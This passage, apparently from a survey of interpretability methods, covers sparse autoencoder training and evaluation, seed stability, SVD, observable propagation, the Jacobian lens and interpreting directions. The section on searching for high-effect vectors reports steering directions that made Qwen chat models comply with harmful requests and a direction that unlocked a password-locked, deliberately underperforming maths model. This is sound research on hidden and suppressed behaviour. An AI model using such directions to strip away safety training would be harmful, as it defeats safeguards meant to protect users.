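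TopK gives every token the same number of active latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch, so a token that needs more latents can have more. At inference, a fixed threshold replaces selection across the batch so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in it. A Matryoshka SAE uses one of the other activation rules and is trained on a sum of reconstruction errors, one for each nested group of latents. This encourages the earliest latents to represent general properties and leaves the details to later ones.

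### Settings and measures

An SAE can find only what the model has computed by the layer it is trained on, so the best layer depends on the concept, as with labelled examples. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for the residual stream and, for MLP layers, transcoders, which predict the layer's output from its input. They list typical dictionary sizes of 2 to 4 times the activation's width in early layers and 8 to 16 times in late ones, though many recent experiments use 20 to 64 times. Common values of k run from 32 to 150.

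A dictionary cannot learn a latent for a property that never occurs in its training text, and it may not learn one for a rare property, which contributes little to the loss. Researchers usually sample from general web text, and the experiments below used between 100 million and 10 billion tokens.

*Variance explained* is 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the mean activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always outputs the mean.

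*Loss recovered* measures how well the language model still predicts text when ĥ replaces h. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0, but 3.2 with the reconstruction and 11.0 when zeros replace the activation. The SAE has recovered (11.0 − 3.2) / (11.0 − 3.0), or 97.5%, of the loss. Zeros in the residual stream raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can score above 90%, so the raw increase of 0.2 is worth reporting too.

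*Active latents per token* is the average L0. Comparing two SAEs is fair only when their average L0s are similar, because more active latents make reconstruction easier.

*Dead latents* never activate, or almost never. They can make up 10 to 50% of a badly tuned dictionary, according to Barez and colleagues. A latent may start out pointing in a direction where there are few activations, or a strong sparsity penalty may suppress it before it becomes useful. Once it stops activating, it gets no gradient and stays dead. Remedies include restarting dead latents on examples that the SAE reconstructs badly, or adding a loss term that trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. Reported rates depend on the cut-off, since a latent that activates on one token in 100,000 may be classed as dead under some definitions even if it detects something rare.

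### Why sparsity merges features

An SAE can do well on all four measures and still have the wrong directions. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, when f₁ and f₂ are both active at strength 1, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. A dictionary with the three true directions needs z₁ = z₂ = 1 to reconstruct this activation, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points along (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1. Both reconstructions are exact, so the merged latent has the lower loss.

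Now give the SAE six latents, one for each feature and one for each pair, each with activation ReLU(2d·h − 1), where d is the latent's direction. The six directions are spaced 60 degrees apart, so for any single feature or pair, the matching latent has activation 1 and the other five have activation 0. The SAE explains all the variance with one active latent per input and no dead latents, but its output doesn't show that a pair consists of two features. The three true latents could not match this even without a penalty. To give the right strength in every case, the vector that reads f₁ would have to be orthogonal to both f₂ and f₃, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is orthogonal to both.

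Merging two features into one latent also reduces the L1 penalty at other angles. Two orthogonal features add 2 to the penalty as separate latents and 1.41 as a merged latent. TopK has no L1 penalty, but a merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of two, so the other place can be used to reduce the error elsewhere. Because the dictionary has a limited number of latents, merging is worthwhile mainly for features that often occur together.

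This explains three common faults. One is composition, where a latent stands for a combination, such as French legal text, although the model may represent "French" and "legal" separately.

Splitting replaces a latent in a small dictionary with several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If a general feature always occurs with one of ten more specific ones, ten latents that each combine the general feature with a specific one need only one active latent at a time, while separate general and specific latents need two. The small dictionary had no room for all ten. Splitting can be useful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". Splitting can also produce latents that respond to a particular word regardless of its meaning.

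Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents both "starts with S" and the word "short". If the direction of the "short" latent includes part of the "starts with S" direction, the "short" latent can reconstruct the activation on its own, and the "starts with S" latent stays at zero on that word. The "starts with S" latent still activates on other words, so its strongest examples look right even though it misses some cases. Researchers find these cases by fitting a linear probe for "starts with S" and looking for words where the probe responds strongly, the latent doesn't, and some other active latent has a direction similar to the probe's. A Matryoshka SAE should reduce absorption, because its first group of latents is too small to include one for "short" and has to use the general "starts with S" latent.

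### The first results in language models

In 2023 the post *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* described dictionaries for layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Most directions responded to single words, but others responded to German, the format of Stack Exchange pages or text in title case. Removing the title-case direction lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4 in one title-case text. The post did not yet compare the results with any baseline.

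Later that year, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. reported that SAE latents in small models were easier to interpret than neurons. By 2024, Templeton et al. had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao et al. had trained them on GPT-4. Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would identify all of a model's features, and later work has tested this more rigorously.

### Agreement between random seeds

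Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn many different latents if their weights start from different random values, which suggests that SAEs don't simply recover a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a pair as shared if both methods gave the same match with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% in Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of latents occurred in only one.

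Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity to the latent paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. So a single SAE misses interpretable directions that another would find.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, found more than 90% of latents shared across seeds. They also found more agreement with L1 than with TopK, and less agreement as the dictionary or k grew.

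Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what the disagreement consists of. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent has a match in another run, using decoder vectors only. The average was about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The fractions depended on the type of SAE:

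| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training helped only up to a point: about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

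As a group, the unstable latents also lay in a subspace that was much the same from one run to the next. One explanation is that when several features share a few dimensions, an SAE can cover those dimensions with many different sets of directions, and the random initialization determines which set it learns. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did find their plane. This shows that features sharing a few dimensions can produce unstable latents, but not that they account for every unstable latent in a real model.

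Their findings make the disagreement less worrying for claims about the whole dictionary, but a claim about one latent still requires checking other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but building it requires several trained SAEs.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve feature recovery through the training algorithm. Their method adjusts the biases to control how often each latent activates. They prove that it finds every feature when the data follow their statistical model, but the proof does not establish that real activations do. An improved variant outperformed the methods they compared it with on language models of up to 2 billion parameters.

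### SAEs on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge where the latent was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for these judgments were close for random and trained models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

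Much of the apparent meaning may come from each token having a fixed embedding. Even in a random model, the word "cat" has the same embedding every time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for "cat" although the model has learned nothing. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the scores fell to near chance.

The latents themselves did differ between trained and random models. In trained models, a latent's strongest activations were spread over more different tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim that average description scores cannot show that SAEs learn more from trained models, but they explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more. Agreement between seeds can show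 the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents almost disappeared when they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, although the descriptions could still score well.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains. With a frozen encoder, the reading vectors stay random while the thresholds and the decoder train. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

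| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description score (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Classifying with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, say, while still answering that people there speak French.

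Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their evidence is strongest for classification with a single latent, where an SAE with random directions did as well as a trained one. An SAE has so many latents that some will correlate with almost any concept.

The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker test than its name suggests, because the SAE can still learn a good deal about the features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random vectors to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that vector as far as the rule allows can raise the cosine to about 0.67, almost enough to count as a match in the seed studies. The fully frozen versions, which cannot adjust in this way, did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn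 when each latent should activate, which is what classification tests.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

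This test is harsh, because Garg and colleagues estimate that reading 20 active features out of 3,200 linearly would need something like 20² × log 3,200 dimensions, which is in the thousands. But TopK's success on the equally common features shows that the directions could be found, and variance explained did not reveal that the other SAEs had failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

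Experiments on the model's output give better evidence about particular latents. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights to pick out latents whose directions should promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". They set 100 of these to zero in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with another latent of matched size that was active at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, the chosen latent had the larger effect on the score of its predicted token, so such latents affect the output in the way their weights suggest. In the Gemma models, though, only about a quarter of latents met the criterion, which leaves most of the dictionary unexplained.

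### SAE latents against plain probes

Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them as a basis for classifiers. An SAE probe classifies texts using a small number of latents, while a plain probe uses the activation itself. The SAE probe loses whatever the reconstruction leaves out. But if the latents match meaningful concepts, it should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the labels, which should help most when data are scarce or noisy.

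Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to good standard methods helps under difficult conditions, using many datasets. They found no consistent gain. SAE latents also performed poorly when the test texts differed from the training texts. Simple methods did about as well as SAEs at exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled data, where SAEs had seemed to have an advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the same work, adds that newer SAEs reconstruct activations better but don't show a matching improvement on these tasks.

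*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also qualifies this conclusion by noting that even a model's true features might give only a slight advantage over a plain probe, in which case the test would be weak evidence about whether SAEs find those features. It cites a 2025 result in which SAE probes beat plain probes on safety-related data, but the SAE probes combined information from several tokens while the plain probes used only one, which may explain the difference.

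The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Plain linear probes did better than SAEs and took little compute. Partly for this reason, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment", but DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 3 models.

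In both studies, as in AxBench, the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labels for it, which favours a probe. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods for known concepts and SAEs for discovering which concepts are there. This is a fair defence of SAEs, since a plain probe cannot be used to find a concept that nobody has labelled. But it also makes the seed and random-model results more important, because researchers who are exploring have no labels with which to recognise a false discovery. Once they have found a candidate concept with an SAE, they can collect examples of it, fit a difference of means or a probe, and check whether the latent still adds anything.

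## Finding directions from a model's weights and from their effects

Contrast sets and sparse autoencoders both start from the activations that texts produce, so they can return directions that later layers ignore. Other methods start from what the model does with a direction. They look for directions that its weight matrices read or write, or directions that change later activations or the output when added to the residual stream. These methods need little text and no concept labels, but they can return a direction that has a large effect even though ordinary activations hardly vary along it.

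### Singular vectors of a weight matrix

Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition (SVD),

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V (v₁, v₂ and so on) are the right singular vectors, and the columns of U are the left singular vectors. The vectors in each set have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Σ holds the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiplying an activation by W gives

Wh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

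Each term projects the activation onto a right singular vector, scales the result and writes it along the matching left singular vector. The matrix amplifies no direction more than v₁.

Singular value decomposition can be applied to two matrices in an attention head. The output–value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head moves between positions. Its right singular vectors are directions the head reads at the source position, and its left singular vectors are directions it writes at the current one. The query–key matrix, W_QK, determines how much weight each source position gets. The score for a pair of positions depends on hᵀW_QK h′, where h comes from the current position and h′ from the source. This score rises when h has a positive component along a left singular vector uᵢ and h′ has one along the corresponding right singular vector vᵢ.

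An MLP also has two matrices. The right singular vectors of its input matrix and the left singular vectors of its output matrix lie in the residual stream, while the other singular vectors lie in the space of neurons. Because the nonlinearity comes between the two matrices, a direction the MLP reads isn't paired with a fixed direction it writes.

Like PCA, SVD returns only orthogonal directions, so it can mix features whose directions are not orthogonal. Suppose a head reads "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and writes the two results in orthogonal directions. The right singular vectors of its matrix are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), with singular values of 1.26 and 0.63. These are the sum and difference of the two reading vectors, scaled to length 1, and neither reads "cat" or "happy" alone.

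Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used SVD to look for separate functions inside single heads and MLPs. They added each component's biases to its matrices, decomposed the matrices and gave every singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1. A direction with mask value m received m times its normal input plus 1 − m times the input from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different answer. (For W_QK, they only scaled the directions down.) They then trained the masks to minimise

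KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …).

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from the original ones, and the second pushes mask values towards zero.

One of the three tasks Ahmad and colleagues studied was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Ahmad and colleagues found that only a few singular directions in these heads mattered for the task, and that these had higher mask values than directions in other heads. On a task about gendered pronouns, they could shift the prediction between "he" and "she" by rescaling single directions.

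The masks show that a few directions are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task, but not that each direction has its own function, because the SVD fixes the axes before the masks are trained. In the example above, a task that needed only "cat" would still require both singular directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the directions they found are hard to interpret.

### Observable propagation

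Someone who knows which output they want to explain can work backwards from it to find a direction for it. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) start from the model's logits, the scores for each vocabulary token before they are converted into probabilities. An observable is a weighted sum of logits, with the weights in a vector n. To study gendered pronouns, for example, one can set n to 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token.

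The method rests on one identity. If a component computes Wx, then n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x, so Wᵀn is the direction along which the component reads whatever affects the observable. Applied to a whole model, the steps are:

1. Choose a path through the model, such as one attention head followed by the output.
2. Multiply n by the transpose of the output matrix W_U, which turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives a direction y in the final stream.
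3. Go backwards along the path. At each attention head, replace y with W_OVᵀy.
4. At each nonlinear step f, replace y with the gradient of y·f(x) at a chosen activation x₀.

For a path through one head, the direction is (W_U W_OV)ᵀn. Suppose W_U's row for "she" minus its row for "he" is (1, −1), and W_OV has rows (3, 0) and (1, 1). The direction is then (2, −1), and its dot product with an input of (1, 1) is 1. Before multiplication by the attention weight, the head turns the same input into (3, 2), which also raises the logit for "she" relative to "he" by 1.

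Attention weights depend on the input, but the method treats them as constants, so it explains what a head moves but not why the head attends to a given position. For MLPs, the gradient gives a linear approximation that holds near x₀. A ReLU neuron that is inactive at x₀ has a gradient of zero, so the method misses it even if it is important on other inputs.

Layer normalisation is a smaller problem. Dunefsky and Cohan prove that taking the gradient through it changes a randomly chosen direction by only a small angle on average, with a bound of about 4 degrees in 768 dimensions. In their comparison with probes, the directions computed with and without layer normalisation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998.

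The directions also predict how two outputs will vary together. If y₁ and y₂ are the directions for two observables, the coupling coefficient is (y₁·y₂)/‖y₁‖². For y₁ = (2, −1) and y₂ = (1, −1), it is 3/5, so an input with a reading of 10 along y₁ should have a reading of about 6 along y₂. The derivation assumes that activations are spread evenly in all directions, which they aren't, but experiments supported the predictions, which were more accurate when the cosine between the directions was higher.

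With these tools, Dunefsky and Cohan found that a model used the same features to predict pronouns and occupations from names, which helps explain its gender bias about occupations. They also compared their directions with probes on pronouns, programming languages and political parties. Their directions did better when labelled data were scarce, as expected, because their method gets from the weights what a probe has to learn from examples.

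### The Jacobian lens

A large model has too many paths to follow practically one at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead measure the effect of all paths together. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary one direction at each layer.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when each coordinate of the stream at layer ℓ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, over the position p of the change and over every position p′ from there on:

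J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(p′) / ∂h_ℓ(p).

If u is a token's row of the output matrix, the token's direction at layer ℓ is

v = J_ℓᵀu.

This is the same backward step as in observable propagation, but with the averaged Jacobian instead of a single path's weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average. So, to first order, v is the direction in which a small step most raises the token's average score across contexts.

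The older logit lens projects activations directly through the output matrix, which is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity and using u at every layer. This works near the end of the model, where few layers remain to transform the activation, but a third of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, v and u are nearly orthogonal.

Averaging separates a model's general tendency to produce a word from its use of a concept in one text. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a modified Jacobian for a single prompt instead of averaging. This matrix reproduces the model's prediction for that prompt almost exactly, but other prompts need a new matrix.

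### J-space and the swap experiments

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the lens directions can span the whole space, in which case any activation is a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of directions, defining J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of at most k lens directions with positive coefficients, where k is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

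They tested the importance of this small part by swapping concepts. They found the coefficients with which two words' directions together best reconstructed the activation, then exchanged those coefficients and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer for the swapped-in concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

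Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This makes it less likely that swapping "spider" worked only because its direction contained some of the direction for "8".

To see whether J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, from a difference of means. They split it into a J-space part, with 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. The results on 90 questions were:

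| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the difference of means | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coefficients held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part produced most of the effect, and the remainder lost most of its own effect when it could not alter J-space in later layers. Some of this advantage follows from the definition, since the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. But the definition does not guarantee that these directions will also carry steps of a calculation that the model does not write out.

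Other computations don't depend on J-space. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage and the experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French", it said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" for "hello", but still continued the passage in Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the heaviest setting, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were essentially unaffected.

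The weights provide further evidence. In the middle layers, an MLP's response to a lens direction rose to roughly ten times its response to a random direction of the same length. The MLP responded about as strongly to the output direction of a neuron in the previous layer as to a random direction.

Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question. The answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures occurred when the original concept's lens direction was weakly active. Swaps of number words failed most often, either because the model handles small numbers outside J-space or because its directions for them differ from the lens directions.

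### Objections to the Jacobian lens

The clearest limitation is the lens's vocabulary, because a concept such as "prompt injection" has no token of its own and appears as two separate words. Other concepts may have no recognisable name in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues offer extensions for phrases but expect that others can improve them. They also found little meaningful content in the first third of the layers, and cannot tell whether those layers lack it or the lens fails to read it.

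Attempts to reproduce the work have had mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* he suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or would not carry over to other models. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on GPT-2. That model is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and leave open whether small ones have a J-space. More tests should follow, because the method needs little data. Nanda finds that ten texts of 128 tokens seem to be enough. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 models, including versions of Gemma and Llama.

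Another objection concerns the comparison with the brain. According to global workspace theory, a small selection of the brain's contents becomes available to many processes at once, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that J-space has a similar role. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, and their colleagues see close parallels. But they note that J-space consists of directions in units that also carry everything else, whereas the theory predicts dedicated neurons. They also suspect that the estimate of about 25 active directions counts the same idea several times. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present in the readings at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

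A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the lens finds a model's variables, not the algorithm that computes them. It can show that "spider" is present before the answer, but not which heads and neurons put it there.

### Searching for vectors with large effects

The Jacobian lens and observable propagation both start from output tokens. A more open-ended search, which needs no target token, looks for a vector of fixed length R that changes the activations at a later layer t as much as possible when added to the residual stream at an early layer s. The researcher then reads the model's output to find out what the vector does.

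Adding a vector θ at layer s changes the activations at layer t by an average of Δ(θ). For a very short vector, Δ(θ) is approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers, so the direction that produces the largest change is J's first right singular vector. A longer vector can also trigger nonlinear responses, such as a neuron that activates only above a threshold. A gap of around ten layers or more between s and t helps because the effects of unimportant directions tend to fade with depth.

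Maximising the size of the change gives one vector per search. Deep causal transcoding instead fits many at once by approximating the whole stretch of layers with a single hidden layer:

Δ(θ) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + α₂σ(v₂·θ)u₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction to add at layer s, each uᵢ is the change it should cause at layer t, and αᵢ is the strength of that effect. The fit matches the derivatives of Δ at zero, so it doesn't require running the model on huge numbers of random vectors. The choice of σ determines how much the fit can use:

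- With σ(x) = x, it uses only the Jacobian, and the solution is the SVD. This is certain to recover the true directions only if they are orthogonal and have distinct strengths.
- With σ(x) = x², it uses second derivatives, which can identify directions that overlap somewhat.
- With σ(x) = eˣ − 1, it uses derivatives of every order. There is no proof that this recovers the true directions, but it worked best in practice.

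Most of the reported tests look for behaviour that training was meant to suppress. On Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, directions fitted only to harmful requests made the model more likely to begin its answer to new harmful requests with "Sure" rather than "Sorry", and the exponential version generalised best. On the 64-layer Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, fitting layers 10 to 20 on a single prompt produced directions that worked on other prompts. Another test used a DeepSeek-Math-7B model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. The best direction raised its accuracy without the password from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden performance.

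The method is also fast. On a 7-billion-parameter model with one training prompt, it produced 512 directions in about 30 seconds on one H100 processor. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it can find directions for behaviour that ordinary inputs don't reveal. The evidence comes from only a few models, though.

### Data, blind spots and normal use

| Method | Data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of weights | None, or prompts for one task to select directions | Overlapping features; computations spread over several components |
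| Observable propagation | A chosen output, plus a typical activation for each nonlinear step | Changes in attention; neurons inactive at that activation; anything unrelated to the output |
| Jacobian lens | 10 to 1,000 unlabelled texts | Concepts without a single-token name; effects that cancel across contexts |
| Search for large effects | One prompt or more | Effects that appear only after layer t; small changes in activations that matter for the output |

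Effects can cancel because they are averaged over contexts. If a direction raises a token's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the model may depend on it in every context.

A direction with a large effect per unit may still matter little on ordinary text, because the model's activations may barely vary along it. The direction's contribution there is roughly its effect per unit multiplied by how far activations vary along it. Suppose one direction raises a logit by 10 per unit, but activations vary along it by only 0.01. It then changes the logit by about 0.1. A direction with an effect of 1 per unit and a variation of 3 changes the logit by about 3, thirty times as much.

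Adding a direction can also affect the output because it overlaps with another direction that the model does use. If the two have a cosine of 0.1, adding 20 units along the first moves the activation 2 units along the second. This may partly explain why the search on Qwen found more than 200 linearly independent directions that all made the model comply with harmful requests. Large additions can also push activations outside their usual range, where the model may respond in ways it never does on ordinary text. To show that the model normally uses a direction, researchers have to measure how far ordinary activations extend along it and check whether removing that component changes the output.

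## Working out what a direction means

The methods described so far return a vector, and researchers must then work out what it represents. The simplest way is to multiply the vector by the model's output matrix, which gives the tokens it promotes. Researchers can also search a corpus for the texts that most activate the vector, or pass the vector to a language model trained to describe activations in words. These methods can give different answers that are all correct. For example, a direction that is active inside an open bracket may promote the closing bracket. The language model has an additional source of error, because its answer may come from facts it learned in training instead of from the vector.

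### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's last step, normalisation followed by the output matrix W_U, to the stream h at an earlier layer:

logits = W_U · norm(h).

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) includes the normalisation for every layer it reads, because W_U always receives normalised vectors in an ordinary run of the model.

The logits of an activation reflect every feature present in it. To interpret a direction v on its own, researchers compute u·v for each token, where u is the token's row of the unembedding matrix W_U, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest values. Suppose u·v is 0.4 for "cold" and −0.2 for "hot". Ignoring the final normalisation, adding 5v to the residual stream after the last layer raises the logit of "cold" by 2 and lowers that of "hot" by 1. This multiplies the odds of "cold" against "hot" by e³, or about 20.

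This calculation covers only v's direct effect on the output. If v comes from an earlier layer, it also affects the output through later layers, which the lens leaves out. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear among the top tokens. Readings from early layers are the least reliable, because training fits the output matrix only to the final layer's format. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) therefore uses only the last ten layers, and treats a reading as a sign that the information can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

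The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) learns an affine map for each layer to correct for differences in representation format. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), its premise is that the middle layers represent things in a rotated basis. The Jacobian lens makes a similar correction using averaged derivatives. Either is a better choice than the plain logit lens for a direction from the middle of a model.

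### Searching a corpus

To find out what activates a direction v, researchers run the model on a large body of text, compare v with the activation at every token, and keep the passages around the best matches. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 10 million tokens of web text in 64-token windows.

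Some researchers rank tokens by the cosine between their activations and a direction v, while others use the dot product, and the two can produce different rankings. An activation of length 100 with 10 units along v has a cosine of 0.1 with it, and an activation of length 10 with 3 units along v has a cosine of 0.3. The dot product ranks the first higher, and the cosine ranks the second higher. The cosine therefore favours tokens whose activations contain little besides v.

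A search can return only what the corpus contains, so the best match may be weak, or may be a passage about something else that overlaps with v. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gained only about 0.025 in cosine similarity each time they doubled the corpus. If that trend continued, a gain of 0.2 would take eight doublings, which would bring the corpus to about 2.5 billion tokens. Even a perfect set of top passages can mislead, because it leaves out passages that activate the direction more weakly.

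For an SAE latent, corpus search should use the encoder row and the logit lens should use the decoder column. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions from the two sources for 100 SAE latents. People judged them similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects and were more complete together, and in another 23% the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept than the activating texts did. Both descriptions of each latent had passed tests, so most of the differences were not mistakes.

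### Activation oracles

Token lists and passages still need someone to work out what they have in common. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, and a placeholder token for each activation v. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the stream h at the placeholder to

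h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

This gives v the same length as the residual stream activation it is added to, so the oracle can also accept SAE directions or the difference between two activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. The oracles answered questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the given activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

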